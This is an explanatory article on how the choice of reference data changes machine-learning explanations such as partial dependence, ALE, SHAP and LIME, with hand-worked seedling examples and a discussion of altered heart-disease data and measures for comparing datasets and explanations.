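# How small changes in a dataset change the explanation of a model

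## How an explanation depends on a dataset

A machine-learning model makes a prediction from a list of features, which are numbers that describe a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. People can rarely tell how a complex model combines features by inspecting it, so researchers have built methods that explain a model by feeding it chosen inputs and summarising the outputs. A global explanation summarises the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, often as a curve of the prediction against one feature. A local explanation covers the prediction for one case, usually by giving each feature a score. People use both kinds to debug models, to audit them and to tell applicants why a bank turned them down.

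Many explanation methods need a dataset as well as a model, and the dataset can matter more than users expect. *Do Not Explain Without Context* (Woźnica, Pękala et al., 2021) describes one heart-disease classifier and two datasets whose histograms nearly match for every feature. The explanation curve for one feature rises on the first dataset but has no trend on the second. An auditor with the first dataset would conclude that the feature pushes the prediction up, while an auditor with the second would conclude that it hardly matters. This can happen without a bug, and the arithmetic behind it is short enough to do by hand.

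### Training, testing and explaining

Training uses data to set a model's parameters, and testing measures the model's errors on rows that were not used in training. Explaining the model also requires data, because the usual methods average its output over a set of rows or compare a case with them. These rows are the reference data, which some authors call background data.

Training and test rows normally come from the same process, and a test score means little if they don't. Reference data don't have to come from that process. Woźnica and colleagues point out that an analyst may choose reference data for a particular question or audience, and that these data need not be the training set or the test set. So a good test score doesn't show that the reference data suit the question.

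Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, intended the explanation to use the training sample. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, report that practitioners still disagree about whether to use the training set or a held-out set, because the training set is usually larger but the model may have overfitted to it.

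### Partial dependence from four rows

Partial dependence (PD), which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the average prediction after an analyst sets one feature to a chosen value in every row. Write f for the model, z for the chosen value and O for all the other features. Then

PD(z) = E[ f(z, O) ] ≈ (1/n) × [ f(z, o₁) + … + f(z, oₙ) ]

where E is an average over the whole population and o₁ to oₙ are the other features' values in the n reference rows. The data distribution enters through O.

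Take an invented model that predicts a seedling's growth in centimetres from grams of fertiliser and two yes/no features, water and light:

growth = 5 + 2 × fertiliser × water × light

Fertiliser helps only seedlings that have both water and light. This is an interaction, which means the effect of one feature on the prediction depends on the value of another. The four reference rows below make up Dataset A.

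| Row | Fertiliser (g) | Water | Light | Prediction at 3 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

We get the PD value at 3 grams by setting fertiliser to 3 in every row, running the model on each row and averaging the predictions, which gives (11 + 11 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 8. The value at 1 gram is (7 + 7 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 6, so the curve rises by 1 cm per gram.

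No seedling in the table behaves like that. The seedlings in rows 1 and 2 gain 2 cm per gram, and those in rows 3 and 4 gain nothing. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed plotting these row-by-row lines, called individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. The PD curve is the average of the ICE curves. If the feature has no interactions in the model, all its ICE curves have the same shape, so the average has that shape too and hides only their differences in height. If the feature has interactions, the shape of the average depends on how many rows of each kind the reference data contain.

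In one of their formulas, a feature X₂ has slope −5 when another feature, X₃, is negative, and slope +5 otherwise. For a model that reproduced the formula exactly, the PD curve for X₂ would have slope −5 + 10p, where p is the share of reference rows with X₃ at or above zero. When p is 0.5, the curve is flat, even though X₂ strongly affects the prediction for every row. It rises when p is 0.6 and falls when p is 0.4.

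### Why matching histograms are not enough

A histogram of X₃ would show the change from 0.5 to 0.6, but other changes leave every histogram the same. For example, Dataset B keeps the seedlings' fertiliser and water values but reassigns the same four light values among them.

| Row | Fertiliser (g) | Water | Light | Prediction at 3 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
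| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The model has not changed, and each column has the same values as in Dataset A, so the histograms are the same too. But no seedling now has both water and light, so the PD value is 5 at every amount, and the line is flat instead of rising.

The marginal distribution of a feature is how its values are spread, ignoring all other features, as shown in a histogram. The joint distribution is how combinations of values are spread, including the correlations between features. A conditional distribution is how some features are spread among the rows where another feature has a given value. For example, the distribution of light among watered seedlings changed, because all of them have light in Dataset A and none do in Dataset B.

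The marginal distributions don't determine the joint distribution. In both datasets, half the seedlings have water and half have light. Let t be the share with both. Then the share with neither is also t, and the shares with water only and with light only are each 0.5 − t. Any t from 0 to 0.5 fits the two histograms, but the PD value at 3 grams is 5 + 6t, which is 8 in Dataset A and 5 in Dataset B, and would be 6.5 if water and light were independent. The histograms of two yes/no features therefore leave one number undetermined. With ten such features, the joint distribution has 1,023 free numbers and the histograms fix ten of them, which leaves 1,013 undetermined.

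Papers often state that PD averages over the "marginal distribution" of the other features. This means their joint distribution without the explained feature, so PD fully accounts for correlations among them. It ignores only the correlation between the explained feature and the rest. In a model with just two features, the only part of the dataset that affects PD for one feature is therefore the histogram of the other. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) uses such a model, whose output is 1 when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and 0 otherwise. At any positive x₁, the PD value is the probability that x₂ is positive. Pairing the x₁ and x₂ values differently cannot change that curve, which is why the seedling example needed a third feature.

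### Accumulated local effects

Because PD ignores that correlation, at 4 grams it evaluates the model on seedlings with 4 grams, water and light. Dataset A contains no such seedlings. This is harmless for the invented formula, but a model fitted to real data may behave erratically where it had no data to learn from. Apley objects that PD's average can include many such predictions.

Apley's alternative is accumulated local effects (ALE), a curve built by adding up small changes in prediction, each averaged over rows near that feature value. With X for the explained feature,

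ALE(z) = ∫ E[ ∂f(v, O)/∂v | X = v ] dv − c

where the integral runs from near the feature's lowest value up to z, and the constant c centres the curve on zero. The distribution enters after the vertical bar: the average covers only the other features' values that go with X = v, which is a conditional distribution.

Software replaces the derivative with differences. It cuts the feature's range into bins, moves each row in a bin from the bin's lower edge to its upper edge, averages the changes in prediction within the bin and sums the averages from left to right. Take Dataset A with bin edges at 0, 2 and 4 grams. Rows 1 and 2 fall in the lower bin, and each prediction changes from 5 to 9, an average change of 4. Rows 3 and 4 fall in the upper bin, and their predictions don't change. Before centring, the ALE curve therefore rises from 0 to 4 over the first two grams and then stays at 4, whereas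 the PD curve on the same rows keeps rising up to 4 grams. Both curves are correct averages, but they differ because the seedlings with more than 2 grams in Dataset A have neither water nor light. On Dataset B the ALE curve is flat too.

The reference data can change the shape of a PD or ALE curve only if the model has interactions between features. If a model adds up one curve per feature, both methods recover each curve on any reference data, up to a vertical shift.

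### SHAP values

A SHAP value is a feature's share of the gap between one prediction and the average prediction on the reference data. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing the gap from game theory, where the Shapley value splits a joint payoff among players. For feature j out of d features,

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

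The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes j. Here v(S) is the average prediction when the features in S keep the case's values and the reference rows supply the other values. The reference data therefore enter every term except the prediction for the complete case. The sum equals the average change in v when feature j is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the case's features one at a time.

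The model predicts a height of 11 cm for a seedling that gets water, light and 3 grams of fertiliser. The average prediction on Dataset A is 6.5 cm, so SHAP divides the difference of 4.5 cm among the three features. Revealing fertiliser first raises the average prediction from 6.5 to 8 cm. Revealing it second, after either water or light, also adds 1.5 cm, and revealing it last raises the prediction from 10 to 11 cm. Fertiliser takes each position in two of the six possible orders, so its SHAP value is (1.5 + 1.5 + 1) / 3, or about 1.33 cm.

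| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Fertiliser | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| Water | 1.58 | 3.25 |
| Light | 1.58 | 2.25 |
| Prediction for the seedling | 11 | 11 |

On Dataset B fertiliser's share drops by more than half, for the same seedling and the same model.

*SHAP* covers more than one way of filling in the missing features. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) with a conditional distribution, which fills in values that are plausible given the known ones, and then approximated it by assuming the features are independent. The table above uses a simpler method that takes the missing values from each reference row, whether or not they fit the known ones. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) distinguishes these versions from a third, which compares the case with a single baseline row. It also shows that the conditional version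 can give credit to a feature the model never uses if that feature correlates with one the model does use.

Even a linear model's explanation depends on the dataset. With independent features, the SHAP value of a feature with weight w is w × (x − E[x]), so changing which feature values appear together in a row has no effect, but changing the average E[x] changes the SHAP value. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains that SHAP reports an average effect and so needs a distribution to average over. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats this background distribution as part of what SHAP estimates. For example, comparing a loan applicant with all applicants answers a different question than comparing the applicant only with those who repaid.

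### Methods with a weaker tie to the data

PD, ALE and SHAP depend directly on reference data. Woźnica and colleagues classify input gradients and LIME as only indirectly dependent on it.

An input gradient is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature, at one input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied it to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), where the pixels with the largest derivatives are those where a small change would alter the class score most. The calculation needs only the model and one input, with no reference rows, so a dataset can affect the explanation only through the model's training. For the seedling with 3 grams of fertiliser, water and light, the derivative for fertiliser is 2, whichever dataset the analyst has.

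*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME creates altered copies of one case, runs the model on them and fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few terms, to the results. The fit gives more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation.

For tables of numbers, LIME uses the dataset more directly than "indirect" suggests. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains that the default software normally takes in a dataset, splits each feature into four bins at the quartiles and records the mean and standard deviation within each bin. It then invents rows by choosing a bin at random for each feature and drawing a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. It draws each feature separately, so the invented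 rows don't reflect correlations in the dataset. For a fixed model with continuous features, changing the features' histograms can therefore change a LIME explanation, but re-pairing the rows, which flattened the PD curve, cannot.

Gradients and LIME scores for a single case depend less on the dataset, but when someone averages them over many cases to get a global explanation, the average again depends on which cases were included.

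### Three routes from a dataset to an explanation

Baniecki and colleagues write an explanation as a function of a model and a dataset, which makes it easy to list the ways a change in the data can affect the explanation.

| What changes | Model | Reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Reference data only | Old | New |
| Model only | Retrained on new data | Old |
| Both | Retrained on new data | New |

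The seedling example changes only the reference data. The model's predictions for any given input stay the same, so a different curve doesn't show that the model has changed. When only the model changes, any lasting difference comes from the new fit, and this affects input gradients and LIME as much as PD. If a bank retrains its credit model every quarter and explains it on the newest customers, the model and the reference data both change, and a before-and-after comparison mixes their effects. Explaining the old model on the new rows, and the new model on the old rows, would help to separate them.

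### Target quantity and sampling noise

Two explanations can also differ by chance. The target quantity is the exact value an explanation method would give for a stated model and reference distribution if it had unlimited data and computation. Estimates of this quantity vary from one finite sample to another, and this variation is called sampling noise.

Suppose Dataset A is a random sample from a population in which half the seedlings have both water and light and half have neither. The target PD value at 3 grams is 8 cm. Another random draw of four seedlings could easily include three with both, which would make the estimate 9.5 cm. Heiß and colleagues show that, for reference rows not used in training, the variance of a PD estimate is the variance of the ICE curves at that point divided by the number of rows, n. In this example the variance is 9/n, so the typical error is 1.5 cm with four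 rows, 0.3 cm with 100 and 0.03 cm with 10,000. For a centred PD curve, this noise is zero if the feature has no interactions in the model. ALE splits the same rows among its bins, so each of its averages uses fewer rows. SHAP also has noise from its computation, because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature and software commonly samples the sets instead of evaluating all of them.

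Retraining adds a different kind of variation, which Heiß and colleagues call model variance. It is the spread of an explanation across models fitted to different training samples. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) likewise distinguishes explaining one fixed model from explaining a learning procedure, which also involves the uncertainty of the fit. Adding reference rows does not reduce this uncertainty.

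If Datasets A and B represent different populations, their partial dependence (PD) estimates would still differ with larger samples. At 3 grams, the PD targets are 8 cm for A and 5 cm for B, and larger samples would bring each estimate closer to its own target.

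## Measuring the distance between two datasets and between two explanations

Datasets A and B have identical histograms, but their PD values at 3 grams differ by 3 cm. Whether that makes the explanation fragile depends on how far apart the datasets are, and common measures of that distance give very different values.

| Measure | What it compares | A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov or Jensen–Shannon distance | One column at a time | 0 in every column |
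| Correlation | Two columns at a time | Water and light go from +1 to −1 |
| Total variation distance | Shares of each complete row | 1, the maximum |
| Classifier accuracy | How well a model can guess a row's dataset | 50% or 100%, depending on the classifier |
| Matched-pair distance | How far rows must move | 1 per row |

### Comparing columns

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance takes every possible cut-off in a numeric column and finds the share of rows at or below it in each dataset. The largest gap between the two shares is the distance. The Jensen–Shannon distance compares two histograms, P and Q, with their average M:

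JS(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

The Jensen–Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical histograms to 1 for histograms with no shared bins. If the share of watered seedlings rose from 50% to 60%, the KS distance would be 0.10 and the Jensen–Shannon distance about 0.085.

Neither distance can detect a change in which values occur together. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tried several tests on 20 artificial data streams, from five families, in which the features keep the same distribution but their relationship with a class label changes. Column-by-column tests, including Jensen–Shannon, flagged no streams in four of the families, while tests that compare combinations of columns flagged all of them. The column-by-column tests succeeded in the fifth family only because a quirk of the generator rescaled the label column.

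Column tests can also raise false alarms. On a table of 137.5 million rows from the e-commerce company Trendyol, a KS test on each column flagged every stretch of the table, including those where the researchers had injected no change. Columns of ID-like numbers caused the false alarms because their values differed sharply between the reference rows and the rest of the table. A model that ignores such a column would have the same PD curves whatever the column contains.

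Comparing correlations between columns detects some changes in how their values are paired. *XGenBoost* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic tables, compares Pearson correlations for numeric columns and the frequency of each pair of values for categorical columns. Pearson correlation measures only straight-line relationships, so it can miss a curved one. Comparing columns two at a time also can't detect a pattern that appears only when three are considered together.

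For example, suppose the seedling model had a third yes/no feature, warmth, and fertiliser helped only seedlings with water, light and warmth. If all three are independent coin flips, one seedling in eight has them all, and the PD curve for fertiliser rises by 2/8 = 0.25 cm per gram. Now suppose water and light are still independent coin flips, but a seedling gets warmth if and only if it has exactly one of them. Any two of the three features are still independent, so comparing the two datasets one pair of these features at a time shows no difference. But no seedling has all three, so the curve is flat.

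### Comparing whole rows

Total variation distance (TV) is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(row) − Q(row)|

The sum runs over every possible combination of values. For two datasets of equal size, TV is the share of rows you would have to replace to turn one into the other. In the warmth example, TV is 0.5.

TV also limits how much a PD curve can change. Baniecki and colleagues prove that if no prediction is larger than B in absolute value, the PD value at any point changes by at most 2B × TV, where TV compares the joint distributions of the other features. For a model that predicts a probability, B is 1, so a TV of 0.05 allows a change of at most 0.10. Subtracting 0.5 from every prediction halves this limit to 0.05, because it lowers both curves equally and leaves no prediction larger than 0.5 in absolute value. Their limit for ALE uses the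 model's steepest slope and the conditional distributions, and it grows from left to right because the curve accumulates differences.

TV does not measure how far a row has moved. Adding 0.001 grams of fertiliser to every seedling in Dataset A would change every row, so the TV between the original and changed tables would be 1. In practice, analysts group continuous values into bins or estimate a smooth density, but both methods become unreliable with many features. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that their numerical estimates of TV are prone to error.

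A classifier can compare the rows of two datasets without binning. The analyst pools equal numbers of rows from both datasets, labels each row with its source, trains a classifier to predict the label and measures the classifier's accuracy on held-out rows. If the distributions are the same, the expected accuracy is 50%, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) applies the same idea to explanations instead of rows.

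The best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, so an accuracy of 55% implies a TV of at least 0.10, apart from sampling noise. But a weak classifier can miss a large difference. *TabGen-ICL* (2025) uses logistic regression, which adds up one weighted term per feature. Logistic regression would do no better than chance on many rows with the patterns of Datasets A and B, because the column averages match. A decision tree that checks water and then light would classify every row correctly, because the two values match in A and differ in B. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) recommends well-tuned gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and warns against overfitting. Even with a strong classifier, the test gives only a lower limit on TV. The guarantee for PD needs an upper limit, so an accuracy of 50% doesn't guarantee similar curves.

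Matched-pair distance, also called Hungarian distance after the algorithm that computes it, takes account of how far rows move. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, pair each row of one dataset with a row of the other so that the total straight-line distance is as small as possible:

d(D₁, D₂) = min Σ ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖

The minimum is over all orderings of the second dataset's rows. The paper describes an average, but its formula is a sum, which grows with the number of rows. Dividing by that number makes datasets of different sizes easier to compare. For A and B the average is 1, because under the best pairing only each seedling's light value has to change.

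This distance depends on units. If the table recorded fertiliser in milligrams, differences in fertiliser would count a thousand times as much. The formula also leaves out the labels, so two training sets with the same features and opposite labels have a distance of zero, even though they would produce very different models.

### Comparing lists of attributions

The simplest way to compare two lists of feature scores, or attributions, is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. Take two explanations of the same prediction:

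| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Second explanation | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Every attribution differs by 0.03, so the Euclidean distance is √(6 × 0.03²), or about 0.07. The top three features are 1, 2 and 3 in the first explanation and 4, 5 and 6 in the second, even though the distance looks small and both lists add up to 0.45. A rejected loan applicant who saw only the top three would get entirely different reasons from the two explanations.

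In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about what makes two explanations disagree. Of these, 21 mentioned different top features, 19 mentioned different signs, and 18 mentioned a different order among the top features. The researchers turned these answers into measures, and later papers added variants.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
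|---|---|---|
| Top-3 overlap | Shared top-3 features, divided by 3 | 0 |
| Top-3 Jaccard distance | 1 − (shared top-3 features ÷ features in either top 3) | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top-3 features with the same sign, divided by 3 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.40 |
| Rank-biased overlap | Average overlap of the top 1, top 2 and so on, with more weight on short lists | 0.51 |

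Sign agreement counts only features that appear in both explanations' top threes, so the score in the example is 0 even though all twelve attributions are positive. Meyer and colleagues also use a measure of whether each top feature of either explanation has the same sign in the other, which is true of every top feature in the example.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) avoids choosing a single k. Hwang and colleagues calculate it for d features as

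RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pˡ⁻¹ Aₗ + pᵈ

where Aₗ is the overlap of the two top-l lists, l runs from 1 to d, and p = 1 − 1/d. In the example, the overlaps are 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, which gives an RBO of 0.51 and a distance of 0.49. This sounds like moderate disagreement, but it is the largest distance that the formula can give for six features, since long lists drawn from the same six features must overlap. Completely reversing the first ranking would give the same score. To judge whether a score is large, Hwang and colleagues compare it with the scores of randomly generated explanations.

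Rank measures have the opposite weakness to Euclidean distance, because they miss changes in magnitude that leave the order intact. Doubling every attribution in the first explanation would move it by 0.19 in Euclidean distance, more than twice the distance in the example, but no rank or sign would change. Rank measures can also make a negligible change look large. If the third and fourth features have attributions of 0.0801 and 0.0800, a tiny change can swap them and reduce the top-3 overlap to two thirds.

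Of the 25 people Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said that attribution values from different methods are not directly comparable. This is a good reason to prefer ranks when comparing SHAP with LIME. That reason doesn't apply when the same method explains the same model on two datasets, so it makes sense to report both a Euclidean distance and a rank measure in that case.

### Comparing curves

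Software calculates a PD or ALE curve at a set of grid points, so an analyst can compare two curves as lists of numbers. The ALE method determines a curve only up to an added constant, so the analyst first centres each ALE curve by subtracting its average from its values. The distance is then the root mean square of the differences between the two curves.

At 1, 2, 3 and 4 grams, the PD values are 6, 7, 8 and 9 cm on Dataset A and 5 cm throughout on Dataset B. The distance between the curves is 2.7 cm before centring and 1.1 cm after it. Most of the raw distance comes from the difference in the curves' average height. The centred distance measures only the difference in shape. Height is meaningful for PD because it is an average prediction, so it is worth reporting separately.

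The distance also depends on the grid of points at which the curves are compared. Evenly spaced points give sparse parts of the feature's range as much weight as crowded ones, while points at quantiles give more weight to the parts with more data. Two curves can have opposite directions and still be a small distance apart, if one rises slightly and the other falls slightly.

### Whether attributions can be reliably separated

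A ranking means little if rerunning the method would reorder it. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose running an explanation method many times on the same model and case, so that each feature gets a distribution of attributions instead of one number. They then measure how little two features' distributions, p and q, overlap:

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

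The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top-ranked features that are all at least a chosen distance apart. The chosen threshold is 0.9.

If the attributions are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by Δ, the distance is (2Φ(z) − 1)/Φ(z), where z = Δ/2σ and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The distance reaches 0.9 when the means differ by about 2.7 standard deviations. In the six-feature example, neighbouring attributions in the ranking differ by 0.01, so the order would count as reliable only if the standard deviation between runs were below about 0.004.

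Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times on 50 cases from each of four datasets. SHAP was generally more stable than LIME, which was more stable than DiCE, which looks for changes to a case that would alter its prediction. For a random forest on two of the datasets, SHAP gave practically identical values in every run, so it scored a perfect 1 for every neighbouring pair.

That score shows only that the computation was repeatable. SHAP and LIME used the same background dataset in every run, so the experiment did not test what happens when the reference data change. Exact SHAP values for the seedling on Dataset B would also be perfectly separable, at 3.25, 2.25 and 0.50, but water's value is 3.25 on Dataset B and only 1.58 on Dataset A. Redrawing the reference rows before each run would make the score reflect some of this sensitivity.

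Conti and colleagues also point out that a method can get a perfect score with arbitrary constants unrelated to the model. Another problem is that two features with the same average attribution can be far apart on this measure if one varies much more between runs, even though neither ranks above the other.

### Average and worst-case sensitivity

Sensitivity is the change in an explanation divided by the change in the data:

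sensitivity = d(explanation, explanation′) / d(data, data′)

From Dataset A to B, the PD value at 3 grams changes by 3 cm and TV is 1, so the sensitivity is 3 cm per unit of TV. Dividing by a KS distance instead would mean dividing by zero, so a sensitivity is meaningful only alongside the two distances used to compute it. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses the word differently. Its "average sensitivity" is the average change in an explanation after small random changes to the case itself, not to the dataset.

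The change in a PD value depends on both how many reference seedlings are replaced and how the replacements are chosen. Suppose 100 reference seedlings come from a population like Dataset A, where half have both water and light, half have neither, and the predictions for the two kinds differ by 6 cm at 3 grams. Replacing ten random seedlings with ten new random ones typically moves the PD value by about 0.13 cm, because most of the differences cancel out. Deliberately replacing ten seedlings that have neither with ten that have both would move it by 10 × 6/100 = 0.6 cm.

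With 10,000 seedlings and the same 10% replaced, the typical random change falls to about 0.013 cm, but the deliberate change is still 0.6 cm. More data reduce the effect of chance but not of a biased selection. Random resampling, such as repeatedly drawing rows from the dataset with replacement, estimates the average case, so finding little change doesn't rule out a small set of rows that would change the conclusion.

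Finding the worst case is harder because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten rows out of 100, so researchers rely on approximations. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) examines methods that look for the small group of rows whose removal would most change a conclusion, such as the sign of a regression coefficient.

Baniecki and colleagues compared random noise with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters a dataset and keeps the versions that change the explanation most. For a neural network that predicts diabetes, the algorithm could drastically change the explanation in most of their tests. On an artificial dataset, large changes were often hard to find. Such a search may miss the dataset that changes the explanation most, so the largest change it finds is a lower limit on the worst case. The TV formula gives an upper limit.

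### Why equal test accuracy is weak evidence

A model can perform equally well on two datasets even when its explanations differ between them. Accuracy depends only on predictions for the test rows, whereas PD and SHAP also run the model on combinations of feature values that may not appear in any row. If seedlings really grew according to the formula, the model would make no errors on either Dataset A or Dataset B, even though the TV distance between them is the maximum possible.

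Woźnica and colleagues called their two heart-disease datasets comparable because the histograms nearly matched, the model had an AUC of 0.93 (calculated only on the original data), and its predictions on the two datasets differed by 0.07 on average. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. None of these checks compares the joint distributions directly.

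Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether an importance ranking is reliable. In one test in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* (2024), models trained on only ten rows had a higher AUC than models using only ten features (0.68 versus 0.62), but were worse at distinguishing the importance of neighbouring features in the ranking.

Two models can make identical predictions on every available row and still have different explanations. On Dataset A, the shorter formula 5 + 2 × fertiliser × water always gives the same prediction as the original, because water and light occur together. For the seedling with 3 grams of fertiliser, light has a SHAP value of 1.58 under the original formula and 0 under the shorter one. Meyer and colleagues found that retraining a neural network on slightly changed data can also change its explanations, even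 when its accuracy stays similar.

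## Two heart-disease datasets with matching histograms and different curves

The seedling datasets and the model are made up, but Woźnica and colleagues got the same kind of result with real medical records and a classifier trained on them.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) dataset covers 303 patients and 13 features, including age, sex, resting blood pressure, cholesterol and maximum heart rate. The diagnosis runs from 0 (no disease) to 4, but experiments have mostly trained models to distinguish 0 from the other values. Woźnica and colleagues trained a support vector classifier on a copy of these data. This model separates two classes with a boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training cases. The boundary can be curved, so the model can contain interactions between features.

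They then altered the records to change the PD curve of one feature, which they identify only as X. The altered dataset has as many rows and columns as the original, and its histograms are almost the same. They changed only the reference data, not the classifier.

The PD curve rises steadily with X on the original data but has no visible trend on the altered data. The ALE curve also loses its upward trend on the altered data, although the alteration was aimed at PD. ALE still averages over the reference rows, so it gives no protection when somebody changes them. People often recommend it to fix PD's problems, and it does avoid many of the unlikely feature combinations that Apley objected to.

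Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, showed that altering the data could make a heart-disease model's PD curve either rise or fall. The mean Jensen–Shannon distance between the features' original and altered histograms was only 0.02 to 0.03. For a yes/no feature, a distance of 0.025 roughly corresponds to the share of yes answers going from 50% to 53%, but a mean over several features can hide a larger change in one of them.

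### How comparable the datasets are

Woźnica and colleagues give three reasons for calling the two datasets comparable, none of them strong: the matching histograms, the AUC of 0.93 and the average difference of 0.07 between predictions.

 

The histograms appear to match, but the paper reports no distance between them. It also doesn't state whether the original rows used to compute the AUC were held out from training. An AUC for the altered data would be hard to interpret because nobody diagnosed the altered patients. Reusing the original diagnoses would assume that the alterations made no difference to the patients' health.

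The 0.07 is not negligible either. If the model's output is a probability, predictions moved by an average of seven percentage points per patient. Over 303 patients, that is the same total change as about 21 patients going from a predicted risk of 0 to a predicted risk of 1. The same average could also come from two situations that doctors would consider different. Every prediction could have moved by 0.07, or a tenth of them could have moved by 0.7 while the rest stayed the same.

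Even a mean absolute difference of zero would not guarantee that the PD curves match. Suppose the seedlings in rows 1 and 2 of Datasets A and B had received no fertiliser. The model predicts 5 cm for all four seedlings in both datasets, so the mean absolute difference is zero and the histograms still match. But the PD curve rises by 1 cm per gram on A and stays flat on B, because the PD calculation includes predictions for rows 1 and 2 with amounts of fertiliser they never received.

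So it is too strong to call the two datasets "comparable". The case supports the narrower claim that two datasets can look alike on the usual checks and still give an auditor opposite impressions of the same model. That is enough to justify the researchers' advice that the auditor, not the developer, should specify the data.

### Chance, tampering and a change of hospital

Someone searched for the altered dataset, so its existence shows that such a dataset is possible, but not how often one would occur. Ordinary sampling noise would be unlikely to produce it. If the output is a probability, one patient's ICE curve can rise or fall by at most 1 between two values of X, so the standard deviation of those changes is at most 1. With 303 new patients from the same population, the typical error in the rise of the PD curve is then at most 1/√303, or about 0.06, and in practice it would usually be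 much smaller. A rise of 0.3 would therefore almost never disappear by chance.

Noise can still affect finer conclusions. Analysts often explain a model on a random subset of rows to save computing time. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) cite a rule of thumb that 100 random points give a relative error of about 10% and 10,000 points give about 1%. They warn that such errors can reorder the features in an importance ranking. By the same rule, 303 points give an error of about 6%.

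*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that PD can mislead when a dataset is small or when features interact strongly. Adding more patients would help with the small dataset but not with the interactions.

A dataset from somewhere else is a case between pure chance and deliberate tampering, and is more common than either. The heart-disease collection could be used to test this case because it has records from Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and a veterans' hospital system in Long Beach, although machine-learning researchers had used only the Cleveland records when the repository's description was written. If missing values allow it, drawing the same classifier's curves for patients from each place would show how an ordinary change of hospital affects them. Woźnica and colleagues did not try this, and it would be better evidence of everyday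 risk than a dataset found by deliberate search.

### Noise and worst-case changes on three other datasets

*On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki et al., 2024) comes closer to measuring how typical the heart-disease result is. Its experiments use three datasets with only continuous features, each with a pre-trained neural network, and change the reference data while keeping the network fixed.

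| Dataset | Rows | Features | Task | Network accuracy | Logistic regression accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | 768 | 9 | Predict diabetes | 77% | 66% |
| HELOC | 9,871 | 23 | Predict whether a borrower repays within two years | 74% | 72% |
| Synthetic | 5,000 | 20 | Artificial classification task | 92% | 83% |

For each dataset, the study explained the network's least important, middling and most important features, each at its 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles, which gave nine explanation values. It then compared random noise, with a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.25, with changes found by searching for the one that would move the explanation furthest. Both kinds of change altered only two features, and each was run five times.

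Random noise is a mild test. With 768 rows, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 typically moves a feature's mean by only about 0.009. The noise also spreads the values out, which can change the average prediction of a curved model, but unlike the search, it has no preferred direction.

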